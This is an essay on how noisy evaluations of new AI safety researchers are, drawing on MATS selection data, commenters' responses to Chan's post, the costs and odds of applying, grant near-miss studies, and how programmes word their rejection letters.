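Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of research ability. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation across the four ratings. Mentors who gave a fellow one high rating tended to rate them highly on the others.

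MATS also had reviewers grade the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that those grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same fellows (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06), and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. Some disagreement is natural, since planning research well is different from doing it well. But the two evaluations agree so little that it is hard to say which one an application should predict.

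A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI provided a more independent check by giving applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. Among the 87 people who completed it, MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between test results and MATS's overall application score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These 87 had already passed earlier rounds that cut about 2,200 applicants to 600, so range restriction may again explain much of the low correlation. The stream rejected 80 of them after the test, yet 29% of those 80 were ranked by at least one MATS stream, so some mentors evidently saw promise in people whom other evaluators had turned down.

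Applications did somewhat better at predicting publications. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a fellow who went on to publish had a 72–78% chance of a higher predicted score than one who didn't. These figures are probably optimistic, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same small groups it had used to build them. Reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records contributed most to the predictions in the two cohorts that had them. Chan calls publication counts a relatively weak indicator of research success, but they may be more useful than he suggests, at least for predicting further publications.

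All these comparisons leave out the people Chan was writing about, so they can't show how many rejected applicants would have done well.

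## How did readers respond, and does the advice hold up?

Most people who commented on *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* agreed with Chan. Several who judge newcomers themselves raised points he left out or only touched on.

### What the commenters added

One commenter, apparently a senior researcher, wrote that junior people "wildly overestimate" how often senior people form confident and lasting negative opinions of them. This commenter almost never formed such an opinion from a single interaction, expected people to change a lot within a year or two, and held poor performance in one job only mildly against someone applying for a different one. If other senior researchers think the same way, a newcomer who fears that one awkward conversation has ruined their reputation is probably wrong. But when a mentor has far more applicants than places, even a faint doubt may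 be enough for the mentor to turn someone down.

Another commenter described a source of error that Chan doesn't discuss. Many AI safety researchers think some of their colleagues' work is mostly useless for reducing existential risk, or even increases it, so a senior researcher who dislikes a newcomer's research direction can easily form a low opinion of the newcomer too. The commenter thought it was fairer to judge senior researchers by their direction, because they should already have developed research taste, and suggested judging juniors on core skills that would be useful in many directions.

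Evaluators don't agree on the core skills either. The MATS analyses found that interpretability mentors weighted maths and research skills heavily, while mentors working on control and oversight (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad) cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The same person could be a weak candidate for one group and a strong one for the other without either group making a mistake. One commenter felt fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding a field that suited them, mechanistic interpretability.

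Chan worries about people who meet a top researcher at a conference and come away discouraged, but some newcomers never meet one. A commenter who mentors newcomers far from the Bay Area and London thought distance made over-updating worse. These newcomers deal with the field through text and occasional calls, so a rejection can be a large part of all the feedback they ever get. The commenter had felt this too, and said that giving a rejection a lot of weight could feel like correct reasoning even to someone who knew the evidence was noisy.

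Another reader often met people who were discouraged because they had no research ideas they believed in. When this reader asked them how many existing research agendas they believed in, they often said fewer than five or ten in the whole field, so they were holding themselves to a standard that most working researchers would fail.

An organiser at Lightcone, which then ran an office for people in the field, quoted the standard paragraph from the rejections they send to people who apply to use it. The paragraph says that the application process is "fairly lightweight", so a "no" is not a strong judgement of someone's work, and it invites applicants to try again with a new project. Chan makes the same argument about applications.

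### The vote and the review

Each year LessWrong users vote on which older posts have held up best. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* explains the process for posts from 2023, the year Chan's was published. A post needed two positive votes to enter a discussion phase and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Voters had a limited budget of points, and strong votes used disproportionately more points than weak ones.

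Chan's post came 122nd of the 214 posts in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, which shows it as number 121 because the list starts at zero. That was too low for the "Best of LessWrong" collection, which took the top 50, but users had written 6,264 posts that year, so reaching the final list was unusual. Chan's technical post on natural abstractions came 14th in LessWrong's ranking, and his earlier post on touching reality came 135th. The votes, cast by 408 people, show how important readers found the post, not whether people really do over-update on rejections.

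One reviewer thought the post was more relevant in late 2024 than when Chan wrote it, because progress in AI was drawing more people to the field while more mentors had moved to doing research themselves. As a result, organisations relied more on systems and rules of thumb to assess newcomers. The reviewer also liked that the title, without its parenthesis, is true of tests of AI models too.

Later events at MATS fit part of this account. Although the number of mentors grew from at least sixteen in the winter of 2022–23 to 100 in MATS's *Summer 2026*, applications grew much faster. MATS now relies on language models to screen and score applicants before mentors choose among them.

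### Chan's own change of mind

In March 2024 Chan posted *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, a list of beliefs he had given up since starting his PhD in 2018. One, which he called embarrassing, was his implicit belief that people were either good enough to do research or not, and that the good ones had never failed an evaluation. OpenAI had turned him down in 2017, so he already fell short of that standard himself.

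The list also includes a mistaken self-assessment. In 2018 Chan expected his strength to be technical thinking or proving theorems, and thought he was unsuited to technical writing and finishing projects. By 2024 he believed that most of his value in the previous two years had come from technical writing and finishing projects. He also wrote that he does fairly badly on IQ tests and unfamiliar maths puzzles, and makes up for it with a good long-term memory. The workshop organiser who doubted his maths in 2015 may have noticed a real weakness and still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

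### What Chan advises

Chan advises readers to test their doubts directly. Someone who thinks they lack a skill should try to learn it, and someone who thinks they can't do a piece of research should try to do it. He recommends applying to jobs and programmes even when rejection seems certain. He also suggests being more ambitious and taking more career risks, because he finds himself encouraging people to aim higher far more often than lower.

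Chan qualifies his advice with the "law of equal and opposite advice", the idea that for any piece of advice, some people need to hear the reverse. He says people who enjoy a job that does some good should probably keep it. He also says that people who are already pushing themselves hard should stop if more effort would hurt them, and that it is fine to rest after a setback. He offers to write a follow-up with the opposite advice if readers take this post too far.

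These caveats are sensible, but readers must work out which group they belong to, and Chan has just argued that newcomers judge themselves badly. An anxious person who needs a push may decide to rest instead, while someone who is exhausted may think they only lack confidence. Exhaustion is easier to notice than research potential, though, so the advice to stop when something hurts is easier to follow than the advice to be ambitious.

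### When is another application worth making?

Whether someone should apply again after a rejection depends on how much time and effort the application takes, how likely it is to succeed, and how much better the place would be than whatever they would do instead. This is true even if the rejection is almost no evidence about their ability.

MATS shows how long the odds have become. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

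| Stage | People remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors' streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest against set criteria. For empirical research, half the score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills. About two thirds of the applicants who didn't get an offer were rejected at these stages, before the streams reviewed them. (According to MATS's description of the process, about 600 people reached the streams, not 804, which would make the share higher.) A rejection at these stages doesn't mean that a senior researcher reviewed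 the applicant's work and judged it inadequate.

The time an application takes is easier to estimate. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, two on the coding test, thirteen on applications to particular streams and three on a work test.

Most applicants drop out before spending that long. Suppose everyone spends six hours on the form and coding test, the 36.5% who reach the streams spend another thirteen, and the 23.6% who get further spend another three. The average cost is then

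6 + 0.365 × 13 + 0.236 × 3 ≈ 11.5 hours

Dividing one person's hours in the winter round by the summer round's 5.7% chance of an offer gives about 200 hours of work per offer, or five full-time weeks. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an applicant with average chances should usually apply. The main programme provides 12 weeks of research, and MATS says about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

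Someone with a tenth of the average chance would need more than 1,000 hours of applications per offer, about half a year of full-time work, even if their rejections all came early, after only six hours each. "Apply even if you're sure they'll say no" is therefore good advice only for people who are wrong to be sure.

Chan's argument about noise affects how applicants should estimate the odds in this calculation. If people are bad at judging themselves, someone who thinks they have almost no chance should move their guess some way towards the average. MATS encourages people to apply even if they don't meet all its criteria, and several past fellows got in without expecting to. But the odds vary a great deal. Among applicants who reached the streams, those with the lowest scores from earlier stages were almost never ranked by any stream.

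### Ten applications instead of one

Applying widely helps, but it helps strong applicants much more than weak ones. The simple model used earlier, with a validity of 0.5, can be extended to ten programmes that each accept 5% of applicants and make independent errors:

| Applicant's ability | Chance at one programme | Chance of at least one offer from ten |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.7% | 6% |
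| Average | 2.9% | 25% |
| One standard deviation above average | 9.3% | 62% |

An applicant picked at random has about a 32% chance of at least one offer. Continuing to apply therefore seems reasonable for people who have no idea how good they are, and very worthwhile for those with some evidence that they are above average. If programmes misjudge applicants in the same ways, applying to more of them would help less than the table suggests.

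One applicant's experience was less discouraging than the published acceptance rates. In *On failing to get EA jobs*, an applicant for early-career work in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible) reported having no AI safety acceptances. CHAI had told applicants it could take only 20 out of 600. A representative of GovAI, an AI governance organisation, had said the competition was so strong that it was "probably not even worth applying". By June 2024 the applicant had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Had they taken that advice everywhere, they would have missed all three. However, people who eventually succeed are more likely to post updates.

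Where people apply also matters. SPAR, a mentored research programme run by Kairos, accepted around 18% of applicants in the round that yeedrag entered. yeedrag recommends applying to about five projects there and looking beyond the famous mentors. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, apparently because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked. The mistake would have looked like any other rejection if two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag hadn't been surprised and got in touch. After a conversation with Kairos, yeedrag joined the programme.

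Less selective programmes are also better for gathering evidence, which is one of Chan's reasons for applying. In the simple model, the result from a programme that takes 5% of applicants accounts for only about 6% of the variance in ability, compared with 16% for a programme that takes half. If a rejection from a very selective programme is weak evidence about an applicant's ability, as Chan argues, then applying there is a poor way to find out whether they are any good. The case for applying there is the chance of getting in. Applicants who want to learn about their ability should learn more by doing a small project and asking someone competent to criticise it.

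### Jobs after the fellowship

People who complete a fellowship still face competition for positions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate in 2026. For comparison, Chan estimated in early 2024 that the field had between 300 and 1,000 full-time safety researchers. Some fellows will have attended more than one programme or will work on policy, but many trained people are clearly looking for positions.

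Chan is right that rejected people can improve, but employers with many good candidates may not need to care. In a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a representative of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggested that applicants with great credentials often lack the background knowledge and particular skills a role requires. A participant, Nicolae, replied that this was normal in a crowded market, where an employer with 300 good applicants picks the one who can deliver fastest with little supervision over one who could be great after a couple of months of training.

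If Nicolae is right, a rejected applicant may have excellent potential and still have little chance of a job until they develop it elsewhere. Chan's advice to learn the missing skills and try the research is therefore probably more useful now than his advice to send more applications, at least for people who have the time and money.

### What happens to people who just miss

AI safety programmes know very little about the people they reject. An audit of 17 talent programmes, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. Research on science funding has better evidence because funders score applications, so researchers can compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should be about equally good.

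In *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared junior scientists who narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly won one. A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's grant system. But the near-miss scientists who remained later outperformed the narrow winners. The departure of weaker scientists could explain part of this advantage, though the researchers concluded that it didn't explain all of it.

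In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied recent PhDs who had applied to a Dutch grant programme. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding as those who narrowly missed one, partly because those who missed out applied for further grants less often.

Together, these studies support Chan's worry better than anything in his post does. Small differences in score had large effects on what people did next, and some of those who gave up were probably as good as people who carried on. The studies don't show that every rejected applicant should persist, because the scientists had finished their training and had almost won a grant. The closest equivalent at MATS in summer 2026 would be the 63 people on the waiting list, a small fraction of the roughly 2,000 who didn't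 get a place. Someone cut in the first round can't assume that their prospects resemble those of a scientist who missed a grant by a point.

### How programmes word their rejections

Applicants could use this evidence better if they knew how close they came to being accepted. Many don't know, because they get the same rejection letter as everyone else. In 2026 an applicant collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all the letters recommended applying again, and nearly half suggested BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses. That is little help to someone who has already taken the courses. Several organisations offered almost nothing beyond the rejection.

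Some programmes now tell rejected applicants more. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for people who nearly got in, people who are overqualified and people who applied to the wrong track. Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected applicants that they were among the strongest. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage received long, personal feedback on their work test, much of it written by a language model. Horizon, which helps people into US policy careers, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

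The person who collected the letters also wrote two templates for a new fellowship in Lisbon, and they show why wording matters. In the first, for people who need a lot more training, the writer tells applicants not to read too much into the decision, says it is no judgement on their potential, and invites them to apply again. This is kind, but applicants don't learn how far they were from getting in, so they could easily think they had only just missed. In the second, for near misses, the writer tells applicants plainly that they were among the strongest.

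Applying again is more likely to work for the second group. The MATS analyses found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. The gap was much smaller among people who reached the streams. Returning applicants may have improved, or those with better prospects may have been more willing to try again. MATS hasn't yet separated the two explanations.

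Telling everyone exactly why they failed would be harder than it sounds. An organiser who has handled admissions for AI Safety Camp, a research programme, explained that this is easy when everyone who meets a fixed standard gets in. But when people compete for a few places, reviewers skim for applications that stand out, and there is usually no more specific reason for rejecting the others than that they didn't. In those cases the organiser recommends telling applicants how strong the competition was and what it took to get in.
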